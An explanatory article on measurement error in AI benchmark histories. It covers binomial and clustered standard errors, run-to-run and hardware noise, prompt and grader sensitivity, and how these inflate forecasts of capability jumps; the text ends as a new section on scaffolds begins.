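# Measurement error and scoring artifacts in AI benchmark histories

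## What a benchmark history records

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and researchers use it to compare AI models. The tasks may be exam questions, programming problems or hacking exercises, and the score is usually the share that a model gets right. People want to know the model's capability, the underlying ability that the score should reflect, but nobody observes it directly. Measurement error is any difference between the recorded score and the score that the model's capability would give under fixed conditions.

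A benchmark history lists models' scores in order of release date. Forecasters use it to estimate how fast AI is improving, and some also use it to estimate the chance of a jump, meaning a gain in capability between successive releases that is far larger than usual. Jumps are rare, so this estimate depends on a few unusual scores, which are the ones most likely to contain a large error.

Building a benchmark history requires choosing which models to include and how to treat the time between records. The research organisation Epoch AI, in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), built each of its series in four ways. One version kept only models that beat every earlier release. Another kept the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two converted the record scores into daily values, so that frequent releases would not look like faster progress. One of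 these carried the last record forward, and the other drew a straight line to the next. Epoch's broad conclusions held in all four versions. The choice of version affects the chance of a jump more than it affects the trend, because a developer that splits one advance into ten small releases leaves no jump in the record.

The dates in a benchmark history can also be misleading. A May 2026 blog post, *How good is Mythos?*, dated other models by their general availability but had to date Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview by its announcement, because only selected partners had access. An earlier date makes a model look further ahead of the trend.

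### From a trend line to the chance of a jump

To estimate the chance of a jump, a forecaster fits a trend to the history, subtracts the trend from each score and fits a probability distribution to the differences. The share of that distribution beyond a given size is the chance of a jump at least that large. Forecasters call it a noise distribution, although the differences are only partly noise.

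Epoch AI followed much the same procedure in a September 2026 analysis of its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The ECI combines many benchmarks into a single scale of model capability using item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing. Between September 2024 and June 2026, thirteen reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, set a record on release. A straight line fitted to their scores rises 14 points a year. For a record model released on 5 November 2026, the line predicts a score of 167.7, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.2 to 173.7. The forecast therefore implies a 5% chance of a score at least six points above the line, which is about five months of progress at the fitted rate.

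Much of that interval's width comes from uncertainty about the scores. Epoch refitted the line to 500 resampled versions of the index. In each, it used a Student-t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails that suits small samples, for the next model's scatter around the line. The 13 central scores scatter around their line with a standard deviation of only about 1.2 points. A forecaster who treated those scores as exact would put the 5% point about two points above the line instead of six.

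Researchers in this field have long converted departures from a trend into time. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation*, a set of case studies from the history of technology, measured jumps by how many years early a gain arrived, and used the term "large discontinuity" only for gains that arrived at least a hundred years early. Most of the jumps at issue in recent AI histories are gains that arrived months early.

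An earlier precedent worked with the sizes of gains instead of departures from a dated line. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, collected 1,552 record improvements on 435 benchmarks up to November 2021. They converted error rates to log-odds, a scale that stretches scores near 0% and 100%, and fitted

$$\log(\text{gain}_t) = \alpha + \beta \log t + \varepsilon_t$$

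where $t$ counts the records so far on a benchmark and $\varepsilon_t$ is normal. The estimate of $\beta$ was about −0.57, so typical gains shrink as records accumulate. The residuals had a standard deviation of about 1. Two standard deviations on this logarithmic scale is a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4, and a normal curve puts roughly 2% of cases above that. Roughly 2% of the model's actual errors were that large. Erdil and Sevilla concluded that gains an order of magnitude above the recent past should come about once in 50 improvements.

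The match supports a normal curve only out to two standard deviations, and it applies to recorded gains. Erdil and Sevilla took their records from Papers with Code, a public catalogue of published results, so their residuals also include any luck or change in test set-up that helped a model set a record.

The release of Claude Mythos Preview shows how much this matters. *How good is Mythos?* fitted trends to earlier record scores to estimate how far ahead the model was. It was almost exactly on trend on CyberGym, a test of hacking skill, but about three months ahead on SWE-bench Pro and ten months ahead on SWE-bench Verified, which are both sets of programming problems. The ten-month lead is suspect because an audit by OpenAI had found at least 16% of the 500 Verified problems to be faulty, which caps a fair score near 84%. Record scores had hardly moved for nearly a year before Mythos Preview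 scored 93.9%. The faulty problems had flattened the trend, and memorised answers may have helped the new model pass them.

Estimates that pool several benchmarks still differ. The post's median estimate across its cyber evaluations put the model less than one month ahead of trend, while Epoch AI put it about seven months ahead on an index of about fifteen cyber benchmarks. Anyone adding this release to a noise distribution has to choose among these figures.

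### The accounting equation

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, wrote down what goes into a recorded score. In words, the equation is

$$\text{observed score} = h(\text{capability};\ \text{benchmark version, protocol, token budget, grader}) + \text{error}$$

The function $h$ converts capability into an expected score. It depends on the benchmark version, the prompt and tools, the number of tokens (fragments of text) the model may use, and the person or program that grades the answers. In its broad sense, "protocol" includes the prompt, tools, surrounding software, token budget and grader, but the equation lists the budget and grader separately because either can change alone. The error term covers the variation that remains when all of these stay fixed. This is mostly run-to-run noise, the variation in the score when the same model takes the same test again.

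Costa does not fit the equation to data. Its use is as an accounting identity, and it becomes more informative when applied to the difference between two releases. Let the capabilities be $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, the test conditions $c_1$ and $c_2$, and the errors $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$. The change in score is then exactly

$$\underbrace{h(\theta_2;c_1)-h(\theta_1;c_1)}_{\text{gain under the old conditions}} + \underbrace{h(\theta_2;c_2)-h(\theta_2;c_1)}_{\text{effect of new conditions}} + \underbrace{\varepsilon_2-\varepsilon_1}_{\text{random error}}$$

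The gain under the old conditions depends on how much capability rose and how steep $h$ is in that region. An apparent jump can therefore come from a real change in capability, random error, changed conditions or the shape of $h$.

The arrival of reasoning models in 2024 is a good candidate for a real change. On three of its four measures, Epoch found a one-off jump followed by progress two to three times as fast as before. The exception was an index built from WeirdML V2, a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, though Epoch had only about a year of earlier data for it. Even a real jump can distort the noise distribution. A single line fitted through both periods systematically misses the scores around the break, which makes the departures from the trend too large. Two separate lines treat the jump as part of the trend, so it disappears from the departures. It is also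 hard to tell a break from chance. The method for detecting accelerations in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper the ECI is based on, produced many false positives on synthetic data.

Random error usually makes large jumps look likelier than they are. If the errors are independent of each other and of the real gains, and each has variance $\sigma^2$, then

$$\text{variance of recorded gains} = \text{variance of real gains} + 2\sigma^2$$

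The factor of two arises because every gain is the difference between two noisy scores. Error can also hide a real jump in capability by lowering a particular release's score. State-space models, which treat capability as a hidden quantity that changes over time, are designed to separate changes in capability from measurement error.

The size of the measurement error can change over a benchmark history. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) models the noise variance as $\sigma_\varepsilon^2/B_t^2$, where $B_t$ is the benchmark's validity at time $t$. Halving the validity quadruples the noise variance, so scores should become noisier as a benchmark ages and loses validity. However, in *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which estimates capability from many benchmarks together, the median standard error fell from 0.187 in the least capable fifth of models to 0.084 in the most capable fifth. Much of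 the variation in standard error was associated with the number of scores each model had. The two results are compatible because a pooled scale can gain precision while a single old test loses it. Both count against fitting one constant error to a whole history.

Changes in test conditions can exaggerate or hide a gain. While testing Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, Anthropic found a bug that limited models to 200,000 tokens of context even when they could take a million. The company reran its older Claude Opus 4.6 and updated the comparison. Fixing the bug for the new model alone could have made part of the resulting score increase look like an improvement in the model. A stricter grader or a smaller token budget for the newer model would hide a real gain.

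A new version of a benchmark can also widen the differences between scores. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. For seven models with results under both METR's first version and its revision, Costa found a slope of 1.21 between the logarithms of the two sets of scores. On a log scale, the difference between two models was therefore about a fifth larger under the revision, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. A series that switches to the revision halfway would show larger gains after the switch even if models improved at a constant rate.

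### Log-odds and the shape of h

The shape of $h$ can make equal gains look unequal. If a model answers a share $p$ of the questions correctly, its odds are $p/(1-p)$, and the natural logarithm of those odds is its log-odds, or logit. A link function is the assumed curve that turns capability into an expected score. The most common choice is the logistic curve, $p = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, where $x$ is capability relative to the test's difficulty, measured in log-odds.

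| Score | Log-odds (rounded) | Points gained since the row above | Points that a further 0.30 log-odds would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | – | 7.4 |
| 73% | 1 | 23 | 5.5 |
| 88% | 2 | 15 | 2.8 |
| 95% | 3 | 7 | 1.2 |
| 98% | 4 | 3 | 0.5 |

Each row is one unit of log-odds above the last, but the gain in percentage points shrinks from 23 to 3. A forecaster who works in raw percentages will see large steps in the middle of a benchmark and small ones near the top, even if capability rises at a constant rate. Pooling these steps can make mid-range gains look like jumps. Near 100% the benchmark reaches saturation, where it barely separates models, and a real jump may add only a point or two.

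Working in log-odds helps only to the extent that the logistic curve is right. Costa compared six models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, with their scores on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. A slope of one would mean that the new test shifts every score by the same amount. The slope was 0.98 in log-odds, which suggests such a shift, but 1.31 in raw percentages, which suggests that the new test stretches the differences between models by nearly a third. Six models are too few to show which curve is right, and MMLU-Pro also changes the content of the questions.

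A clear trend over time does not show that a capability scale is correct either. *The Price of Intelligence* reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between estimated capability and release date across 757 models, but notes that almost any competent measure would pass this check. Rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so any link function that keeps the order would leave it unchanged while altering the size of every gain. The chance of a jump depends on those sizes.

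Scoring rules are also part of $h$, and some can reverse a trend as well as stretch it. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) tested language models as forecasters in simulated worlds. More capable models did better on yes-or-no questions (a correlation of +0.45), but worse at long horizons on matched questions about quantities, where the rule grades the whole forecast distribution (−0.42). Yes-or-no scores derived from those distribution forecasts again favoured the more capable models, so the question format did not cause the reversal. Threshold scoring, which gives credit only when an answer passes a cut-off, can turn a smooth gain into a step.

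### An invented example

An invented case lets us check a method against a known truth. Suppose that a benchmark has 400 equally hard questions, each scored right or wrong, and that a developer releases one new model each quarter. Because the questions are equally hard, we can describe a model's capability with a single number, its log-odds of answering any one of them correctly. The true gain per release averages 0.30 log-odds, with a standard deviation of 0.10.

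The forecaster knows neither figure and sees only the number of correct answers each quarter. From this record, the forecaster must estimate the chance that one release brings a gain of at least 0.80 log-odds, which is 0.5 above the average. The estimate will depend on how much of the spread in the record comes from the test, and on the distribution that the forecaster fits to the rest.

The difference in score between an average gain and a gain of 0.80 also depends on where the developer's models start on the curve. From a score of 50%, an average gain raises the expected result to 230 correct answers, and a gain of 0.80 raises it to 276. From about 95%, the expected results are 386 and 391, a difference that a few lucky answers could produce.

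## Measuring run-to-run noise

A model can answer a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next, so its score varies even when nothing about the test changes. If the model has the same chance $p$ of answering each of $n$ questions, and the answers are independent, its score has the binomial standard error

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error is the standard deviation of the score over many imagined repeats of the test. About 95% of repeats fall within 1.96 standard errors of the expected score. The invented benchmark has 400 questions, so at a true success rate of 50% the standard error is $\sqrt{0.25/400}=0.025$, or 2.5 percentage points. Dividing a small error by $p(1-p)$, the slope of the logistic curve, converts it to log-odds, which here gives 0.025/0.25, or 0.10. The error in log-odds grows near a benchmark's ceiling.

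A gain is the difference between two scores, so it includes the error in both. Suppose one model answers 200 of 400 questions correctly and its successor answers 230. The recorded gain is 0.30 log-odds. Each score has a standard error of about 0.10, so the standard error of the gain is $\sqrt{0.10^2+0.10^2}$, or about 0.14. The 95% interval runs from 0.02 to 0.58, so this gain, which is of average size, is barely distinguishable from no gain.

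While scores stay near 50%, the recorded gains have a variance of $0.10^2+2\times0.10^2=0.03$, so their standard deviation is 0.17, compared with 0.10 for the true gains. A gain of 0.80 is five standard deviations above the average if we use the true standard deviation, but only 2.9 if we use the recorded one. A forecaster who fits a distribution to the recorded gains will greatly overstate the chance of a true gain that large.

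### Fixed questions and new questions

Real questions differ in difficulty, so a score also depends on which questions the benchmark's makers happened to choose. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the score on question $i$ into $x_i$, the model's average over endless attempts at that question, and the luck of one attempt, with variance $\sigma_i^2$. If the questions are a random sample from a large pool, the variance of the benchmark score is

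$$\text{Var}(\bar s)=\frac{\text{Var}(x)+E[\sigma_i^2]}{n}$$

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls the part from $\text{Var}(x)$ data noise and the part from $E[\sigma_i^2]$ prediction noise, which is another name for run-to-run noise. If every model answers the same questions, and the forecaster only wants to know how the models would do on those questions again, only run-to-run noise matters. A claim about the wider skill has to account for both kinds of noise, because another equally good set of questions would have given a different score.

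Wang illustrates the difference between rerun noise and question-sampling noise with two models that take the same 100 true-or-false questions and get 50 and 52 right. Suppose each model always gives the same answer to a given question. Rerunning the test would then change neither score, but across new sets of 100 questions each model's score would have a standard deviation of about five. The two-question lead is therefore weak evidence that one model is better.

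For right-or-wrong questions with one attempt each, the binomial formula gives the sum of both parts. In the invented benchmark, all questions are equally hard, so $\text{Var}(x)$ is zero and the whole 2.5 points is run-to-run noise. A real benchmark has many questions that a model almost always or almost never solves, and these add little run-to-run noise. Wang found that success rates on individual questions roughly follow the U-shaped Beta$(p,1-p)$ distribution. The two parts are then equal, so run-to-run noise is about 71% of the binomial standard error.

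Published error bars sometimes leave out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. A Terminal-Bench leaderboard hosted by Snorkel AI lists a top score of 84.7% with a 95% interval of ±2.1 points. Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, had fewer than 100 tasks, so a binomial interval for a single run would be at least ±7 points. Wang criticises the benchmark's intervals for leaving out the choice of tasks. The criticism is right for claims about command-line skill in general, but a forecaster who tracks models' scores on the same tasks needs something closer to the ±2.1-point interval.

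### Related questions

Some benchmarks ask several questions about one passage or translate one problem into many languages. A model that misunderstands the passage may fail all of its questions, so they carry less information than unrelated ones. Miller's clustered standard error accounts for this. In compact form it is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c D_c^2}$$

where $D_c$ is the model's total score on cluster $c$ minus the total it would have if every question in the cluster had scored the benchmark average. If the model tends to pass or fail whole clusters, these differences are large and the error bar widens. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points against a naive 0.44, a ratio of 3.05. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 maths problems in ten languages, and only 1.10 on the reading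 test RACE-H.

This formula needs the total score on every cluster. Without those totals, a forecaster can multiply the naive standard error by

$$\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of questions per cluster and $\rho$ is the correlation between questions in the same cluster. The value of $\rho$ varies a great deal between benchmarks. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, estimated it at 0.74 for GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of each maths problem from a template. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, but 9.2 points when all 100 came from ten templates. On SWE-bench Verified, where the clusters are software repositories, the correlation was only about 0.037.

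You cannot estimate $\rho$ from a model's results on a test with very few clusters, but you can estimate it from other models' results. Qiu found that intervals built by resampling the clusters contained the true score only 53% of the time when 40 SWE-bench tasks came from two repositories. Widening the ordinary interval using a $\rho$ estimated from ten other public submissions raised coverage to about 95%.

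Clustering increases the error from the choice of questions. It normally doesn't affect run-to-run noise because, once the questions are fixed, random variation on one question is independent of random variation on the others. A server fault that stops many tasks in the same run is an exception.

### Repeated runs and paired differences

If a tester runs each question $K$ times and averages the answers, the variance of the score becomes

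$$\text{Var}(\bar s)=\frac{\text{Var}(x)+E[\sigma_i^2]/K}{n}$$

Averaging ten runs on a fixed set of questions cuts the noise variance to a tenth of that of a single run. Repetition helps less when the claim is about new questions. In Miller's example, with difficulty spread evenly from 0 to 1, two runs cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. With $K$ runs on $n$ questions, the tester should average each question's answers and compute the standard error from those $n$ averages. Treating all $nK$ answers as independent makes the error bar too small.

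Repeated runs also allow a direct measurement of the noise. Estimating the variance on each question and adding up the results works better than taking the standard deviation of the $K$ total scores, because a handful of totals gives a poor estimate. In Wang's simulation of 100 questions with five answers each, the estimate from total scores had about 500 times the variance of the per-question estimate.

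When two models take the same questions, a paired comparison removes much of the error from question choice. Miller's formula for the difference between models A and B is

$$\text{SE}_{A-B}=\sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2+\text{SE}_B^2-2\,\text{SE}_A\text{SE}_B\,r}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two models' scores across questions. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, reports correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for frontier models on popular benchmarks. If both models have the same standard error, the error in their difference is then between 0.77 and 1.18 times that figure. Without pairing it would be 1.41 times.

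At a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference between two models' scores equals the standard error of one score. Wang found that this roughly held across many benchmarks and over 100,000 pairs of models, and recommends it as a rule of thumb: $\text{SE}_{A-B}\approx\text{SE}_A$. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, the lead that a model scoring 50% needs for statistical significance is about 11 points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with pairing and many runs.

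Pairing doesn't reduce the standard error of a gain on the invented benchmark, which stays at 0.14 log-odds. The questions are equally hard, so two models' scores are uncorrelated across questions. Wang's rule would give a standard error of 0.10, which is too small.

### Small benchmarks

The 95% interval is usually calculated as ±1.96 of these standard errors. This relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results follow a nearly normal curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on 80,000 simulated sets of results with known true success rates. With 100 questions, the 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The method also fails when a model gets every question right or every question wrong. A model that gets 20 out of 20 right has an estimated standard error of zero, which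 implies certainty after only 20 questions.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements for a single score. The Wilson interval is

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed score and $z$ is 1.96. The Bayesian replacement begins by treating every success rate as equally likely. After $S$ correct answers out of $n$, the success rate follows a Beta$(1+S,\,1+n-S)$ distribution, and the middle 95% of that distribution is the interval. For 20 out of 20, both methods put the lower limit at about 84%. For 200 out of 400, both give nearly the same answer as the normal interval, about 45% to 55%.

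The Bayesian method extends easily to gains in log-odds. The forecaster draws a few thousand success rates from each model's Beta distribution, converts them to log-odds and subtracts the older model's values from the newer model's. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval for the gain, and it stays finite even when a model has answered everything correctly. This interval ignores pairing, so it is usually too wide for two models that answered the same questions. Bowyer and colleagues provide code for paired and clustered results. In their simulations of small clustered benchmarks, Miller's clustered standard error gave intervals that were too narrow, and only a Bayesian model of the clusters had the right coverage at every size.

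### Measured noise from seeds and serving

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small reasoning models 20 times each on three sets of maths problems, changing only the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of random choices. Their paper, *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The top of that range cannot be right for AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, because 30 independent right-or-wrong answers have a standard deviation of at most 9.1 points. The 15-point figure may be the difference between the best and worst runs. In the same paper's standardised results, the standard deviation was mostly about 3 to 9 points on AIME'24 and under 2 on the 500 problems of MATH500.

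Noise this large can make a model appear to improve when it hasn't. The developers of OpenRS, a family of fine-tuned models, reported gains of 10 to 15% over the model they started from. When Hochlehnert and colleagues repeated the tests, they found no statistically significant gain. They recommend using at least ten random seeds for small benchmarks.

A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where it always chooses the most likely next token. This happens because computers round numbers, and the order in which they add them affects the rounding. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that servers process many users' requests in batches, and the batch size can change that order. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then diverges.

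*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured how much scores varied at temperature zero across 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. With 16-bit numbers, accuracy on AIME'24 had a standard deviation of up to 9 points, about the same as the percentage of heads in 30 coin flips. With 32-bit numbers, the standard deviation was close to zero.

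Small differences between runs have more time to grow when a model works as an agent, using tools over many steps. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three models on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. They used two scaffolds (the software that connects a model to its tools) and two temperatures with each model, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times. Within each combination, the standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points, and the best and worst runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens, then slightly different phrases, and solved the problem in only one of the runs.

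Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the noise in these tests, and it lowered one model's score from 31.4% to 20.4%. Miller had advised against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, partly because doing so changes the behaviour being tested.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that when scores have a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, detecting a two-point improvement 80% of the time takes nine runs of each agent. Detecting a one-point improvement equally often takes 36 runs of each.

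In an early measurement, *SWE-agent* (2024) reported a smaller standard deviation, 0.49 points, across six runs with GPT-4 on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-problem version of the benchmark. The table compares some of these measurements with the binomial formula.

| Test and model | Runs | Mean score | Binomial standard error (points) | Measured standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24, R1-Distill 1.5B (Hochlehnert and colleagues) | 10 | 28.7% | 8.3 | 4.8 |
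| MATH500, R1-Distill 1.5B (Hochlehnert and colleagues) | 3 | 84.9% | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified, DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym (Bjarnason and colleagues) | 10 | 34.4% | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Devstral-2 on nano-agent (Bjarnason and colleagues) | 10 | 63.5% | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Lite, GPT-4 (*SWE-agent*) | 6 | 17.9% | 2.2 | 0.5 |

The measured noise is below the binomial figure in every row, as the theory predicts for questions of unequal difficulty. The ratio of measured to binomial noise ranges from about 0.2 to 0.7, so the 0.71 implied by Wang's Beta curve is at the high end. Standard deviations from so few runs are uncertain, especially the one from three runs.

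### Hardware and time limits

Repeating a test on the same machines does not reveal errors that those machines cause every time. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters, and average scores on AIME'24 differed by up to 8 points for one model and 6 for another. Part of that difference is due to chance. If each average covered ten runs with a standard deviation of 6 points, the highest and lowest of five averages would typically differ by about 4 points by chance alone.

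The effect is clearer for agents, which run programs and can exhaust a computer's memory. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes a test of one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. The strictest setting stopped a task as soon as it exceeded its recommended resources, and the loosest had no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than under the strictest setting. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks to 0.5%, which explains only part of the gain. Raising the limit to three times the recommended resources reduced errors without significantly changing the score. Removing the limit entirely raised the success rate by almost 4 more points but reduced errors by only 1.6, because the agent could use methods that needed more memory.

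The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points across 227 problems, with ten attempts at each. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates seemed to vary with the time of day, though it did not measure this. It advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the test set-ups are documented and match.

Time limits can also affect some models more than others. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to reset the resources in version 4.0 and gave every task an eight-hour limit. Frontier models then rarely or never ran out of time, although Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes did. Sonnet used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5.

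A constant set-up distorts a noise distribution little, because most of its effect cancels when the forecaster subtracts one score from the next. If the set-up changes between two releases, for example through a new prompt, the effect of that change remains in the difference, and adding more questions or runs will not average it out.

### Scores without an error bar

Many historical scores have no error bar. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a post for the machine-learning conference ICLR, describes the use of such statistics as uneven. A forecaster can usually estimate a rough error bar from the score and the number of questions.

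An estimate of run-to-run noise starts with the number of questions the developer actually ran. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for its o3 and o4-mini models. Omitting the other 23 hardly changes the standard error, but it could change the score. A model that solved 70% of the 477 would have scored 67% on the full set if it had failed all the missing problems.

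The next step is to compute the binomial standard error and convert it to log-odds, or to use a Beta distribution instead if the benchmark has fewer than a few hundred questions or the score is near 0% or 100%. Run-to-run noise in a single score is about 0.7 times the binomial error, divided by $\sqrt K$ if the developer averaged $K$ runs. For a gain between two models that each took the same questions once, the standard error is the binomial error of one score, following Wang's rule. If they took different questions, the standard error combines the two binomial errors without any reduction, and is widened for clustering with a correlation borrowed from other models' results.

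Agent scores from undocumented set-ups need a separate margin of error because resource settings can affect the score. In Anthropic's test, scores differed by just under 2 points across moderate resource settings and by 6 points between the extremes.

A reconstructed error bar may be too large or too small, and either error distorts the estimated chance of a jump. In the invented example, the recorded gains have a variance of 0.03, of which noise contributes 0.02. A forecaster who applied Wang's rule would subtract only 0.01 and conclude that true gains have a standard deviation of 0.14 instead of 0.10, which would overstate the chance of a jump. For Devstral-2, the binomial formula would overstate the run-to-run variance nearly fourfold, and subtracting that much would understate the chance of a jump. Measuring the noise directly is worthwhile where question-level results are public. Otherwise,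 the forecaster should repeat the whole calculation with run-to-run noise at 0.2 and at 1.0 times the binomial figure, and report both answers.

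## Prompts, scaffolds and other changes in test conditions

The program that runs a benchmark inserts each question into a template, sends the text to the model and extracts the answer from the reply. The template sets the wording of the instruction, any worked examples, the characters that separate them, and the order and labels of the options. Testers make these choices differently. Epoch AI compared four public programs for running GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, and found four different templates and default temperatures ranging from 0 to 1.

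A new prompt template can change the model's answer. A language model computes the probability of each next token from all the text before it, so even a different separator can shift those probabilities. If the model is nearly undecided between two options, that shift may be enough to change its answer. Reordering the options can also change the answer if the model tends to favour a certain position.

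A new template can also change the wording of an answer but not its content, so that the scoring program misreads it. A program that searches for "Answer: B" will mark "The correct option is B" as wrong. Some multiple-choice tests compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the option letters instead of scoring its reply. Those probabilities are a poor guide to the model's answer if it would have started its reply with a full sentence.

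### Early studies of prompt formats

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, wrote a grammar that generates prompt formats with the same meaning, differing only in details such as capitalization, spacing, separators and option numbering. For each of 53 classification tasks, their tool FormatSpread sampled ten formats and searched for the best and worst, running most of its tests on the formats most likely to be extreme. The median spread between best and worst was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76.

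Unlike a standard deviation, a spread grows with the number of formats tested. Ten draws from a normal curve span about 3.1 standard deviations on average, so a spread of 7.5 points implies a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. For GPT-3.5, Sclar and colleagues found a similar median spread of 6.4 points, but across 320 formats. That many draws span about 5.8 standard deviations, so the implied standard deviation is only 1.1 points. The normal curve is a rough guide here because a few formats produced very low scores.

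Using the same prompt for every model does not remove the problem. Sclar and colleagues found that a format that suits one model often does not suit another. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) found the same with paraphrased instructions in *State of What Art?*, which tested 20 models on 39 tasks. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered the performance of Flan-T5-large by an average of 28% and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%, so no single correction for that wording would work for both.

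Testing hundreds of prompts is expensive. Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, cut the cost with a method called PromptEval. In its simplest form, the chance that a model answers question $j$ correctly under template $i$ is

$$P(\text{correct}_{ij})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\beta_j)}}$$

where $\theta_i$ measures how well the template works and $\beta_j$ how hard the question is. All templates share the same question difficulties, so a fit to a small sample of template-question pairs can predict the rest. On MMLU, the test of knowledge in many subjects, PromptEval estimated the distribution of scores over 100 templates for the price of about two ordinary runs.

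Polo and colleagues also ran all 100 templates on 15 open models. Within a single subject, the best and worst templates were typically about 10 points apart, but averaging over all 57 subjects made the gap much smaller. Template effects partly cancel across subjects, so a narrow benchmark needs a larger allowance for them than a broad one.

### Answer matching

Much of this sensitivity may come from the grading. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. They graded the answers both with conventional rules and with a language model that compared each reply with the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the standard deviation of Google's Gemma-2 scores across templates was 28 points under the conventional rule, which compared option probabilities, and 0.5 points with the model as grader.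 Switching to the model grader also raised the average correlation between rankings of the four open models under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92.

Hua and colleagues graded answers to MATH, a set of competition problems, with a program that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions, and rankings were as stable as with the model grader.

Individual answers still changed with the template. Human annotators judged one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. On GPQA-Diamond, only 52% of the questions received the same verdict under every template. The overall score can stay steady because gains on some questions offset losses on others, as also happens with run-to-run noise.

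Grading does not explain all the variation in scores. *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the effect of changing only the character between worked examples. Across 30 characters, MMLU scores varied by 18 to 29 points for three small open models and by 46 points for GPT-4o. On a lookup task, good separators increased the model's attention to the relevant parts of the examples, which suggests that the character affects how the model processes its input. GPT-4o's standard deviation across the 30 characters was 8.8 points, so the 46-point spread came from a few very bad choices and greatly overstates the typical error.

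### Reasoning models

Recent reasoning models seem much less sensitive to prompts. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight of them 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test under three prompts. One simply asked for the answer, one prescribed a method, and one required a single-letter answer. No model's overall score differed significantly between prompts, and shuffling the answer options had no meaningful effect. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, Ku could rule out differences of two points or more between prompts.

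A two-point limit is loose for scores this close to 100%. GPT-5 scored 98.8% under the plain prompt, and a drop to 96.8% would be one unit of log-odds, more than three times the average gain in the invented example. Two small models are a better test because they scored around 60%. Their scores varied by only 1.3 and 1.5 points across the prompts, or about 0.06 log-odds.

Other tests also suggest that prompt wording has little effect on recent models. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for OpenAI's gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but repeated runs with the same set-up varied about as much. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of choices rather than accuracy, found no reliable shift in the behaviour of four recent models across 262 paraphrased prompts. Prompt wording is therefore a larger concern in the older part of a benchmark history.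 Turning reasoning off, however, lowered scores in Ku's tests by up to 8 points.

### Scaffolds and tools

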